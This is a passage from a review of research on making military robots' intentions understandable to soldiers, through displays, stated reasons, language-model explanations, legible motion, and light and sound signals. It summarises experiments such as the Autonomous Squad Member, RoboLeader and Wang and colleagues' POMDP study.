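- status, motivator and projections (levels 1 to 3, without uncertainty)
- all of these plus uncertainty

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department, reports that when the ASM met an obstacle, participants answered situation-awareness (SAGAT) questions about the robot's status, its reasons and what would happen next.

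People understood the robot's current status about equally well with all four displays. They understood its reasons better with projections than with status and motivator alone, and they predicted its future better with projections than with either simpler display. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports effect sizes (η²) of 0.061 and 0.066 for these two results, so the choice of display accounted for only about 6% or 7% of the variation in scores. Trust was also higher with projections than with either simpler display (η² = 0.097), and workload did not differ.

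Selkowitz and colleagues summarise these results as greater awareness and trust with higher-level displays. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016), an earlier conference paper on the experiment, reports more specifically that people did best when the display added predictions to actions and reasons.

Adding the motivator icon to the status display didn't significantly improve people's understanding of the robot's reasons, even though that was its purpose. According to Bhaskara's account, the display with projections wasn't significantly better than the status-only display on this measure either. The status-only display may already have explained part of the robot's reasoning, since the 2018 article lists the strongest current influence on that reasoning among the level 1 items. People may also have worked out the reasons from the predictions.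 Someone who sees that a detour will save ten minutes and use no extra battery can guess why the robot chose it.

The researchers found neither a further gain nor any harm from showing uncertainty. Awareness and trust scores with the fullest display didn't differ significantly from those with any other version. Bhaskara suggests that too much information may have overwhelmed people. Showing uncertainty may also have had no effect, or caused a loss too small for the experiment to detect.

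### Why the two results differ

Sample size and design probably explain much of this. In the first experiment, scores on the awareness questions typically had a standard deviation of around 15 percentage points. With 15 people per group, an ordinary test could detect only differences of roughly 11 points or more. In the second experiment, each person's scores could be compared across displays. If scores varied as much as before and had a correlation of 0.5 between displays, 60 people would be enough to detect a difference of about 4 points. Boyce and colleagues recommended treating their experiment as a pilot and said that testing each person on every display might have revealed more differences.

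The questions also changed between the experiments. Several in the first tested memory of the screen or the session. One was how many times the participant had stopped to answer questions, which a better explanation of the robot's behaviour would not help them answer. The questions in the second experiment were about the robot's status, reasons and future, which matched the information the displays added.

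The display design also differed between the two experiments. Group 3 in the first experiment had two similar sets of resource icons on one screen, while the later version put the action, the motivator and the prediction in one panel. The better result with projections may therefore come from the clearer design as much as from the added information. No one compared the old and new designs with the same content, so the two effects can't be separated.

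Every participant used all four displays, so they could see which one had the most information and may have rated it as more trustworthy because they thought that was the expected answer. Varying the order of the displays doesn't prevent this. The effect matters less for the SAGAT questions, which have right and wrong answers, than for the trust ratings.

### What students can show about soldiers

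Participants in the first experiment sat at a computer in a quiet room rather than wearing a small screen on their chest, and their only task was to watch the robot. The researchers used a camera to check whether anyone was falling asleep, which is a risk in a passive task but differs from the risks of a patrol. The second experiment was closer to a soldier's situation because participants also had to look for threats, but they still didn't have to walk, carry weight or fear being shot.

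Some findings should transfer to soldiers. If students with time to look can't tell what an icon means, soldiers under fire are unlikely to do better unless training compensates. Testing with students is a cheap way to find confusing symbols before anyone builds the hardware. It can also show that information is readable, as the zones were in the first experiment.

The benefits are harder to transfer to the field, because students in a simulator had the chance to read the robot's predictions, whereas a soldier may never look down. The workload questionnaire also wouldn't necessarily capture the risk of looking at a screen, since a two-second glance may feel effortless even though nobody is watching the treeline during it. A field test would need to record where soldiers look and what they miss while looking there.

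Soldiers also know things that students don't, so they may recognise that a robot has chosen an exposed route without needing an icon, and they may want information that means little to a student. Cha and colleagues write that the prototypes drew on work with active-duty personnel, but that the researchers simplified the interfaces for university participants. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much detail an experienced squad could use. Everyone in the first experiment also had to pass a colour-vision test, because the icons depended on red, yellow and green. A display issued to all soldiers would need shapes or words as well.

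Participants in the first experiment only watched and answered questions, and neither experiment measured whether anyone stopped the robot when it was wrong. The experiments also didn't compare a reliable robot with an unreliable one, so it is unclear whether the higher trust in the second experiment was justified or excessive. A third ASM experiment later varied the robot's reliability.

### How much information is enough

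Findings from other experiments differ on which information helps. In a route-planning study that Bhaskara reviews, participants guided a simulated team of soldiers and a robot while trying to save fuel. They used the least fuel when the display gave reasons for each route. When the display also predicted overall resource use, they used more fuel, but still less than with the basic display. The predictions seem to have hindered participants in this study, although predictions were the most useful addition to the ASM's display.

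Showing uncertainty also helps in some tasks. In another experiment in the review, participants chose between two plans for a group of uncrewed vehicles, and the plan the software recommended was sometimes wrong. They correctly rejected a wrong recommendation 67% of the time when the display gave reasons, and 81% when it also showed the software's uncertainties. That information was relevant to their decision, whereas people watching the ASM had no plan to reject. Cha and colleagues also suggest that an infantry squad has to act too fast for uncertainty to be much use, while a planner has time to think about it.

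*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse and rich feedback more directly. In the study, 25 people used a joystick to pick up objects with a robot arm that shared control with them. The software guessed which object the person wanted and helped to move the arm towards it. The final command was (1 − α) times the person's input plus α times the robot's, where α rose with the software's confidence. At α = 0.7, for example, the robot's input would have more than twice the weight of the person's, so a wrong guess would pull the arm towards the wrong object.

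Participants tried the arm without assistance, with assistance but no feedback, and with four kinds of feedback:

| | Sparse | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| On a tablet | A box round the object the software thinks the person wants | Boxes round every candidate, with names and confidence scores |
| Spoken | The object's name, whenever the guess changes | The confidence for each candidate above 40% |

All four kinds of feedback improved coordination in two tasks, one putting groceries on shelves and the other sorting recycling from a cluttered table. With feedback, the software's guess matched the person's goal more of the time (F(4,96) = 8.15 for shelving and 20.89 for sorting, both p < 0.001) and changed less often. Since the guessing software was the same throughout, the improvement must have come from how people used the joystick once they knew what the robot was trying to do. There was no significant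 difference between sparse and rich feedback, or between the tablet and speech, so knowing the robot's current goal was enough to improve coordination.

In the sorting task, the single box on the tablet raised average trust from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.033 after correction for multiple tests). No other kind of feedback raised trust significantly in that task, and none did in the shelving task. Belsare and colleagues had expected feedback to increase trust in general.

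People's preferences depended on the task. For shelving, 13 of the 25 participants preferred the rich display on the tablet and six preferred the sparse one. For the more cluttered sorting task, four chose the rich display and 12 chose the sparse one. One participant said they found the confidence numbers helpful during shelving but didn't look at them during sorting. Rich speech was the least popular form of feedback in both tasks, since people had to listen to it while steering and couldn't skip the parts they didn't need.

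### From a robot arm to a ground robot

The clearest lesson for a ground robot's display is to show the robot's current goal first. If the robot is driving to the wrong farmhouse, a screen that names its destination gives the squad leader a chance to notice, even if it doesn't list every destination the software considered. The alternatives could be one tap away for someone who has stopped and has time to compare them.

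The preference for a tablet over speech is less likely to carry over to a squad. The people using the arm were looking at a table with a screen beside it, and a box round an object on the screen matched something in front of them. A soldier on the move has to watch the ground and the treeline. Some of the arm's users preferred brief speech because they didn't have to look away from their work. For a squad, a short sound or a single word when the robot changes its goal may work better than an icon they have to check, provided the soldiers can hear it and it doesn't give away their position.

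Unlike a soldier with an autonomous robot, the arm's users were also steering constantly, so they could correct a wrong guess within moments of seeing it. A soldier who sees that the robot has the wrong goal needs a separate control to stop or redirect it.

Mistakes can also take longer to discover with ground robots: an arm that reaches for the wrong bottle wastes a few seconds, but a robot that sets off with too little charge may drive for half an hour before anyone finds out. Predictions are therefore more valuable for ground robots than the arm study alone suggests, which is consistent with the second ASM experiment. For the robot with the yellow battery icon, "can reach farmhouse, can't return" takes up little more of the screen than the icon does, and it gives squad leaders what they need to decide.

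## Robots that state the reasons for their decisions

The icons on the Autonomous Squad Member's display could show that time was the robot's strongest motivator, but not which obstacle was delaying it. A sentence such as "the bridge ahead is flooded" gives the squad leader a cause to check, and the leader can hear it through an earpiece without looking down. To produce such a sentence, the software needs a step that turns part of its decision process into words.

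### From probabilities to a sentence

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), Wang, Pynadath and Hill generated explanations from the calculations of a simulated reconnaissance robot. The robot scans each building before a human teammate enters and advises them whether to put on protective gear. It plans with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when some facts are hidden.

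The robot can't observe directly whether there are gunmen inside, so its software keeps a probability for each possibility. Engineers call this set of probabilities a belief. After each sensor reading, the software updates it with a standard formula:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

b(s) is the old probability of state s, and b′(s′) is the new probability of state s′ after the robot takes action a and receives reading o. The sum over s accounts for how the world may have changed since the last update. O is the chance of getting that reading if the world is in state s′. Dividing by the overall chance of the reading makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

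Suppose a building has a 20% chance of having gunmen inside. Nobody enters or leaves during the scan, so only the camera's result changes that probability. The camera misses gunmen in 30% of dangerous buildings and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such buildings, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The camera detects nothing in 60 of the dangerous buildings and 720 of the safe ones, so the probability of danger after a clear image is 60/780, or about 8%.

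Then the microphone picks up hostile voices. Suppose this happens in 60% of dangerous buildings and 10% of safe ones, whatever the camera has detected. That leaves 36 dangerous buildings and 72 safe ones, and the probability of danger rises to 36/108, or 33%.

The robot now compares the expected results of its recommendations. In the simulation, gear takes about 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off. If a person without gear meets danger, they die and the team has to search the whole town again. Suppose this outcome counts in the model as a loss of 600 seconds. After the clear camera image alone, going in without gear has an expected loss of about 46 seconds (600 × 60/780), which is less than the 60 seconds for gear. After the microphone reading, the expected loss rises to 200 seconds, so the robot recommends gear, even though the building is still probably safe.

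Wang and colleagues wrote sentence templates for each part of the model, which the software fills in with the current values. In this example, they could produce sentences like these:

| Part of the model | Value in the example | Sentence the person reads |
|---|---|---|
| Action (A) | Recommend gear | "Put on protective gear before you go in." |
| State (S), as a belief | 33% danger, 67% safe | "I am 67% confident that the building is safe." |
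| Transition probabilities (P) | Outcome of each choice | "Without gear, you have a 33% chance of being killed." |
| Observations (Ω) | Clear image, hostile voices | "My camera detected no gunmen. My microphone picked up hostile voices." |
| Observation function (O) | 30% of gunmen missed | "My camera misses gunmen 30% of the time." |
| Reward (R) | 60 seconds against 200 | "Gear will delay you, but less than going in without it is likely to." |

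All six sentences accurately describe the calculation, but some would be confusing alone. A soldier who hears that the building is probably safe and that they should put on gear may think the robot has contradicted itself. Those two statements leave out how harmful a mistake would be, which the reward specifies.

The templates use percentages partly because of research on how people understand risk. Wang and colleagues cite a medical study in which people made better decisions with percentages than with frequencies such as "2 out of 3", although they said they preferred words to numbers.

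### Six versions of one robot

To test the explanations, Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people online and analysed data from the 140 who completed the study. Only one of them was on active military service. Each participant worked with one of six versions of the robot on three missions of eight buildings each. Three versions were always right. The other three had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes called a dangerous building safe. About one in six of their assessments was wrong.

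Every version stated whether it assessed the building as safe or dangerous. Some gave no explanation, some added a confidence percentage, and others listed what the camera, the microphone and a sensor for chemical and other weapons had detected. These are the results for the robot with the faulty camera:

| Average result, faulty camera | No explanation | Confidence | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
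| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

Both kinds of explanation significantly improved every result except the share of recommendations followed, and the two kinds did not differ significantly from each other. With the robot that was always right, explanations did not significantly change any result, perhaps because people had no errors to look for.

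People who received an explanation trusted the faulty robot almost as much as others trusted the perfect one, whose trust scores ranged from 6.18 to 6.57, but their decisions suggest that they had also learned when not to follow it. If one recommendation in six was wrong in every group, the averages imply that people without an explanation followed about 78% of the right recommendations and 57% of the wrong ones. By the same estimate, people shown the confidence percentage followed about 96% of the right ones and 28% of the wrong ones, and people shown the sensor readings followed about 91% of the right ones and 34% of the wrong ones.

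These estimates are rough because teams that had to start again visited some buildings more than once. But they show why the total share of recommendations followed is a poor measure of calibrated trust. People followed more good advice and less bad advice, and these changes partly cancelled out in the total.

The confidence percentage served as a warning because the other sensors still worked. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might pick up hostile speech, and the conflict between the readings lowered the robot's confidence. A person could learn to ignore any assessment below, say, 75%. But if smoke blocked the camera while engine noise drowned out the voices, the sensors might agree on the wrong answer and the percentage would stay high.

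Wang and colleagues were concerned that people who saw only a percentage felt they understood how the robot made decisions, even though it had told them nothing about the process and they couldn't have known that the camera was at fault. Someone who read the sensor reports could have identified the fault by noticing that the camera kept missing what the microphone picked up. The study didn't test whether anyone did, because it measured understanding only by asking people how well they understood.

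### RoboLeader and the fog ahead

In the RoboLeader experiments, people could check the software's reasons against other sources of information. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments, each with 60 participants in three groups of 20. Participants supervised a convoy of a crewed vehicle, a UGV and an uncrewed aircraft through three simulated missions of about half an hour. They also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from a commander.

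RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes over the three missions, and six of them were wrong. One group got no reasons, another got a reason such as dense fog, and the third got both a reason and the age of the report it was based on, such as one hour. The commander sent all three groups messages confirming some hazards and reporting that others had cleared, so everyone had the information to identify the wrong recommendations.

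In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the original route but not on the alternative. In the second, it showed hazards on both.

| Average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: wrong recommendations accepted (out of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| First experiment: trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Second experiment: wrong recommendations accepted (out of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
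| Second experiment: right recommendations rejected (out of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Second experiment: trust (12 to 84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, a short reason cut the number of wrong recommendations people accepted by about two-thirds (p = 0.001). Six of the 20 people who got no reason accepted every wrong recommendation. The reason probably helped because people could compare it with other information. If RoboLeader gives fog as its reason and the commander has just reported that the fog has cleared, the recommendation is probably wrong. Without a reason, people had to work out which message was relevant while also watching for threats.

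Adding the age of the report removed most of this benefit. The group that saw the age accepted significantly more wrong recommendations than the group that got only the reason (p = 0.016), yet reported significantly more trust in the software (p = 0.029). Trust did not differ significantly between the group that got no reason and the group that got only the reason.

Wright and colleagues had added the information's age to encourage people to judge its quality. They concluded that the age was ambiguous and that people responded by deferring to RoboLeader. An hour-old report of fog could mean that the fog is still there or that it has had time to lift. People may instead have had too much to read. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a paper on participants' eye movements, suggests that the fullest messages probably overwhelmed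 people, while those who got no reason were probably complacent. However, people who got the fullest messages did not report a higher overall workload, which fits ambiguity better than overload.

A POMDP could remove some of that ambiguity, because its update formula allows for changes over time. If fog has a 30% chance of lifting each hour and doesn't return, the chance that it is still there is 70% one hour after a report and 24% after four hours. The robot could then say "There is a 24% chance that the road is still foggy" instead of "reported four hours ago", which leaves the reader to estimate that chance. The experiments didn't test a message like this.

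In the second experiment, RoboLeader's reasons covered the hazards on both routes and rated the weight of each as high, medium or low. The reasons had no significant effect on how many wrong recommendations people accepted. All three groups accepted few, perhaps because they could compare the routes themselves. But they also rejected more than three of the 12 right recommendations on average, compared with about one in the first experiment. Seeing more of the map seems to have made people more willing to overrule RoboLeader, whether it was right or wrong.

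The second experiment also showed clearer individual differences. Before the missions, participants completed a questionnaire that estimates how prone someone is to complacency with automation. Those with low scores rejected more of the wrong recommendations (p = 0.008). This gap was significant in both groups that received reasons and absent in the group that received none. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests that reasons hurt people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone.

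The evidence for that is weak. The direct test of whether the gap depended on the kind of message was not significant, and each comparison within a group had only about ten people per side. The first experiment found no effect of the complacency score. An army would need stronger evidence before giving soldiers different displays based on a questionnaire.

### Questions and corrections

A fixed message may not contain the reason a person needs, so some designers let people ask for it. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) describe MIRIAM, a conversational assistant for supervising remote robots. In one exchange, an operator asks why an underwater vehicle is spiralling upwards, and MIRIAM replies that the vehicle is going to get a GPS fix. Without that answer, the operator might take the movement for a fault. Hastie and colleagues report that an earlier study found MIRIAM improved operators'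 situation awareness when they used it alongside a graphical display.

Their own experiment examined how much people should delegate to such an assistant. Twenty-five participants had three minutes to deal with an emergency on a simulated oil rig, communicating with a team of robots through the assistant, a talking robot head. In one run they chose which robots to send and where, and in the other they approved the assistant's proposals. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the two runs.

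People who started by approving proposals expected the assistant to make errors a median of 10% of the time, compared with 20% for those who started by giving orders. The difference appeared on only one of 14 questionnaire items, after Hastie and colleagues divided participants by the order of their runs. They also didn't measure whether either expectation was accurate, so the result can't show which way of starting leads to better calibrated trust.

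Asking a robot a question is of limited use if the person can't act on the answer. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, describe two ways for a person to intervene, by changing the weights the software gives to its goals or by changing the plan itself. In their example, a ground robot is late to inspect a bridge. The operator can give timeliness more weight and let the software replan, or suggest sending an aircraft and let the software predict the result.

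In the building example, a soldier may know that the hostile voices come from a television. If the robot can accept that correction, it discards the microphone reading, the probability of danger falls back to 8%, and it recommends going in without gear. Another soldier may accept the 33% probability but be under fire in the street, where waiting is dangerous. If each second spent on gear counts four times as much, putting on gear has a penalty of 240 and going in at once has a penalty of 200, so the robot again recommends going in without gear.

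Either soldier could also ignore the recommendation. That would be faster, but the software's model wouldn't change and might cause the same disagreement at the next building. As with the repaired footbridge, the soldier who knows about the television can correct the robot only after learning its reason, which a confidence percentage wouldn't reveal.

A robot can also ask its teammates questions. In *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming* (Lakhmani, 2019), participants worked with a simulated robot on a task similar to surrounding and searching an area. Some robots only gave information, while others also asked for it. Participants found the robots that asked questions more likeable and intelligent, but missed more targets when working with them. For a soldier watching a treeline, the missed targets could matter more than a better impression of the robot, so a robot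 should probably ask questions only when a decision depends on the answer.

In work on automation more generally, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but that letting them choose the level of transparency brought no further gain over a fixed setting. A designer therefore can't assume that people given the choice will ask for a reason when they most need one. A robot that has just changed its destination should probably state the reason without waiting to be asked.

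Some decisions involve more than one robot's reasons. *Navigating Team Cognition* describes a person, two ground robots and an aircraft searching for a suspicious package before a convoy arrives. The aircraft can look for a remote detonator or watch for an ambush, but not both. Using the proposed Goal Terrain display, people and software would negotiate the choice by comparing how each option would change the convoy's chances of arriving safely and on time. The designers have not yet tested the display with users.

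### Reasons written by language models

Two-way exchange needs software that can understand what people mean, which was still a serious obstacle in 2019. Barnes and colleagues gave the example of a robot told to put a glass of water down, which has to work out that it should find a table, not drop the glass. They considered a small fixed vocabulary more efficient for simple commands. For harder tasks, they described specialised forms of English that software could process.

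By 2025 and 2026, designers could use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, to interpret such requests and write the replies. In one arrangement, a conventional planner still makes the decision, and the language model turns the planner's record into a sentence. That record includes the sensor readings, the probabilities and the expected penalty for each option. The model can also handle questions that have no prewritten template. If a soldier asks what would make the robot change its advice, the software can rerun the planner with different readings and the model can describe the results.

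A language model may add a plausible detail that isn't in the record. In the detour example, the planner's log shows the same rise in path cost for a fallen tree as for a misjudged puddle. The model could write that a tree had blocked the road, since that is a common cause of detours, and the squad leader might then mark a usable road as blocked. A template that reported only the rise in path cost would be less helpful, but it wouldn't mislead anyone about the cause.

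Software can catch some of these additions by checking that every object, reading and number in the sentence also appears in the record. If the check fails, the software can use a template instead. Checking the stated cause is harder, since a sentence can contain only true facts and still give the wrong one as the cause.

In another arrangement, the language model also chooses the action. There may then be no separate list of probabilities and costs to check the explanation against. The same network produces both the decision and the explanation, and people can't confirm the explanation just by reading it. Barnes and colleagues call deep learning in general notoriously opaque and write that it may need an extra layer of processing to make its results understandable. That layer could also be wrong about what the network did.

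Fluent language may also matter less than it seems. In the first experiment, RoboLeader's most effective explanation was a few words naming a hazard, and people made worse decisions when it gave a longer message. Neither that study nor the one by Wang and colleagues used a language model, so their results don't show whether people would check a more naturally worded explanation as carefully. Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same facts as a template and as free text, making some of the recommendations wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones people accepted.

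### Whether the stated reason caused the decision

The main objection to generated explanations is that the reason a robot states may not be what caused it to act. An explanation is faithful if the factors it names determined the decision. An unfaithful explanation may falsely reassure someone who checks it. If a robot reports that it turned because of fog, and there is fog, the leader will probably accept the turn, even if a faulty position reading caused it.

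One way to test faithfulness is to change the factor named in the explanation, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. In the building example, removing the microphone reading lowers the probability of danger from 33% to 8%, and the recommendation changes. "I recommend gear because I heard hostile voices" is therefore faithful. Removing the clear camera image raises the probability to 60%, and the robot still recommends gear. An explanation that cited the camera image would be unfaithful, even though the robot received that image.

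Explanations made from templates are faithful when they come directly from the numbers the planner used, as with the robot Wang and colleagues simulated, but they can still leave out what matters. A list of sensor readings doesn't show which reading determined the decision, and a confidence percentage doesn't show how bad a mistake would be. Templates also can't guarantee faithful explanations for a robot whose decisions come from a large neural network, because such a network may have no number that stands for "gunmen inside".

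Another reply is that people may not need the true cause if the explanation helps them make better decisions. The results of Wang and colleagues support this up to a point, since a percentage helped people decide when to follow the robot about as well as the sensor readings did. For that purpose, the percentage only has to match how often the robot is right. Engineers can check the robot's records to see whether about 67 of every 100 assessments made with 67% confidence were correct. But a technician who has to repair the robot or a soldier who wants to correct it needs to know which sensor failed, and giving them a false cause could be worse than giving them none.

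Before they give a robot to a crew, engineers can also take its recorded decisions, including those of a neural network, and test whether changing one factor changes the decision. For instance, they could alter the part of the camera image that shows the puddle and see whether the robot still takes the detour. This takes many runs, and an altered image may be so unlike real scenes that the network reacts to the alteration itself. But unlike asking people whether an explanation sounds convincing, it tests the explanation against the robot's behaviour.

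A robot's stated reason can match its calculation and still be wrong about the world. Suppose a crack in the lens makes the camera miss 80% of gunmen, but the software still uses the old figure of 30%. After a clear image, and before any microphone reading, the robot calculates an 8% chance of danger and recommends going in without gear. The real chance is 160/880, or about 18%, high enough to justify the gear. If the robot says "I am 92% confident that the building is safe," it accurately reports the calculation behind its bad advice. A soldier who has seen the crack would have a better chance of catching the mistake if the robot also stated the 30% miss rate it used for its camera.

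## Movement, lights and projections on the robot itself

Soldiers need an earpiece or a screen to receive a robot's stated reasons, but people standing nearby without either can still watch it move. Fraune and Knepper report in *But Where Are You Going?!* that workers at a large warehouse paid most attention to how the robots around them moved. Designers can therefore shape a robot's path to show where it is going, or add lights, sounds or projected arrows to the vehicle.

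### How a path reveals a goal

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines legibility and predictability mathematically. Legibility depends on how well an observer can guess the robot's goal from its path, and predictability on how well an observer who knows the goal can guess the path.

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, score the legibility of a path ξ with this formula:

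Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ₀₋ₜ) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the robot's true goal, and ξ₀₋ₜ is the part of the path the observer has seen by time t. P is the probability the observer assigns to the true goal after seeing that part. f(t) is a weight that is larger earlier in the trip, such as T − t, where T is the trip's total duration. Both integrals run from 0 to T, so the score is a weighted average between 0 and 1.

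The formula also needs a model of how people guess. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect the robot to be efficient. For each possible goal G, the model compares the cost of going there by the path so far with the cost of going there directly:

P(G | ξ₀₋ₜ) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(ξ₀₋ₜ) − V(Q, G)) ÷ exp(−V(S, G))

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved, C is the cost of the path so far, and V is the lowest possible cost of getting from one place to another. S is the starting point and Q is the robot's current position. A goal becomes less likely when the robot's path would be a wasteful way to reach it.

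### Two gaps in a wall

Suppose the squad's robot faces a long wall 20 metres away with two gaps in it, one 5 metres to the left of straight ahead and the other 5 metres to the right. The robot is going to the right-hand gap, but a soldier watching from behind doesn't know that. The robot could drive straight to the gap, or it could swing wide, going first to a point 8 metres forward and 6 metres to the right and then on to the gap.

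Count one unit of cost per metre. The gaps are equally far from the start and the soldier thinks them equally likely, so most of the terms cancel:

P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r − l))

Here r and l are the distances from the robot to the right-hand and left-hand gaps. After 5 metres of the wide path, r is 16.12 and l is 17.89, which gives 85%.

| | Straight path | Wide path |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20.6 m | 22.0 m |
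| Probability of the right-hand gap after 2.5 m | 58% | 69% |
| After 5 m | 68% | 85% |
| After 10 m | 89% | 99% |
| Legibility score, with f(t) = T − t | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The wide path is 1.4 metres (about 7%) longer, but the soldier reaches 90% confidence after 6 metres instead of a little over 10. At one metre per second, the soldier gets about four seconds more warning and the robot arrives 1.4 seconds later. The robot needs the detour only while someone is close enough to get in its way, so the delay need not grow with the length of the mission.

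The wide path is worse for a soldier who already knows the goal. The model makes each path's probability proportional to exp(−C), so this soldier would consider the wide path about a quarter as likely as the straight one and might wonder what the robot was avoiding. A squad that has agreed on the route may therefore be better off with the straight path.

Exaggeration helps only up to a point, but with two goals, the formula's score keeps rising as the robot swings further out. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how inefficient the path could be and tested seven versions, from the most efficient to a very exaggerated one. They analysed answers from 297 people, each of whom watched one video and stopped it when they felt sure of the goal. Moderate exaggeration led to significantly faster correct answers than the efficient path, and more exaggeration brought no further benefit. In a follow-up,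 90 people saw only the first half of a video. They were most confident with the moderate version, while the most exaggerated path made people more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither goal.

The "robot" in these videos was a dot on a plain background, and the planner's other main example was a robot arm reaching for objects. The results support the idea that a small early deviation helps, but they can't show how far a vehicle should deviate when crossing a field.

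### Passing someone in a corridor

A soldier who meets the robot on a narrow path needs to know which side it will pass on, which may be unclear even when its destination is obvious. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, studied this situation with a real wheeled robot in a corridor 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. The 45 participants each walked back and forth placing stickers at the two ends while the robot came towards them. Each participant encountered five versions of the robot's software.

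To compare the versions, the researchers calculated how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They considered an encounter settled once that distance stayed above 0.8 metres. They also estimated how much of the avoidance the robot did.

| What the robot's motion signalled | Settled before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|
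| Passing side, reinforcing the side that was emerging between the two | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Passing side, chosen to suit the person's movement | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Passing side, fixed at random | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Nothing beyond avoiding collisions | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% |

Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing, because the straight line down a corridor is already the most legible path to its end. The two adaptive versions both signalled and gave way, so their results mix the two effects. The random version is better evidence for signalling because it ignored which side the person preferred. It still settled encounters about a second earlier than the version with no signal, and people's walking speed changed less abruptly. Part of that second may come from the robot moving aside sooner, although people did most of the avoiding in every version.

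Participants' ratings were less clear. They rated the adaptive versions as more competent than the version with no signal, but not more competent than the random one. No version scored significantly better on whether participants could quickly tell where the robot was heading. That question may have been too easy to distinguish the versions, because the corridor had only two ends.

Soldiers will often be looking at something else. Goyal and colleagues model inattention by dividing every cost by a number λ, which makes the observer less certain. With λ = 3 in the two-gap example, the soldier's confidence after 5 metres falls to 56% for the straight path and 64% for the wide one. In a second experiment, another 45 people listened to a recording and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. The adaptive versions settled encounters 1.8 to 2.4 seconds before closest approach, compared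 with 0.8 seconds for the version with no signal. People no longer rated the versions differently, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit. The robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second on a flat laboratory floor, so the experiment did not test faster vehicles.

Movement can also show that a robot is giving way. *Design and evaluation of nonverbal motion cues for human-robot spatial interaction* compared slowing down, rotating and backing away as ways for a robot to let a pedestrian through a doorway, and found backing away the most socially acceptable. People may also be least likely to mistake backing away for a fault.

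### What people guess from lights and sounds

Lights and sounds let a robot signal before it moves. A light's colour can show the robot's mode, its flashing rate can show urgency, and its position or a sweeping pattern can show direction. A tone can signal a change or a warning, but listeners have to learn what each tone means. The robot can also state a direction or a cause in speech, if people are close enough to hear it and understand the language.

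In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared several of these channels on one robot. They showed 210 people online videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and asked what it would do next. With no signal, about 14% of answers were correct, roughly what random guessing among the six options would give. Leaning, crouching and similar body movements raised this to 44%, indicator lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text on a display to 88%. The speech and text stated the answer outright, with phrases such as "turning left". The researchers had also enlarged the display to make it visible in the videos, so a small sign on a muddy vehicle would probably do worse.

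People's confidence did not match their accuracy. When the robot gave no signal, they rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, though they were nearly always wrong. When it signalled with body movements, they were right three times as often but slightly less confident, at about 4.2. A robot that gives no signal may therefore leave people unaware that they have misread it.

Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, tested signals in person as well. They used a wheeled industrial robot with a strip of lights, and for some trials mounted a small humanoid robot on top to speak and gesture. In all, 97 people watched videos online and 139 saw the robot in a museum, where an operator controlled it by hand. These are the shares of answers that identified each message:

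| Message | Light signal | Lights | Speech and gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something has gone wrong | Pulsing red | 77% | 91% |
| The robot wants attention | Pulsing white | 39% | 85% |
| The robot is about to turn | Sweeping yellow | 33% | 77% |

People know red as a warning from traffic lights and household devices. The yellow turn signal also came from cars, but most people didn't recognise it on a robot. Across all the messages, the average share of correct answers fell from 65% online to 35% in the museum, and the drop was largest for lights. Noise, distractions and poor viewing angles probably contributed, and all three are more common in the field, so Cohen and colleagues' video results are probably optimistic too.

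People also tend to read red as a sign of an error. Schreiter and colleagues used the same pulsing red for an internal fault and for a blocked path, and 77% of people took the signal at the blocked path for an error. A squad leader seeing it would know that the robot needs help, but not whether to move a branch or call a technician. When the robot said that the way was blocked and asked someone to clear it, only 54% chose "error". The list of answers had no option for a blocked path, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the sentence was less clear.

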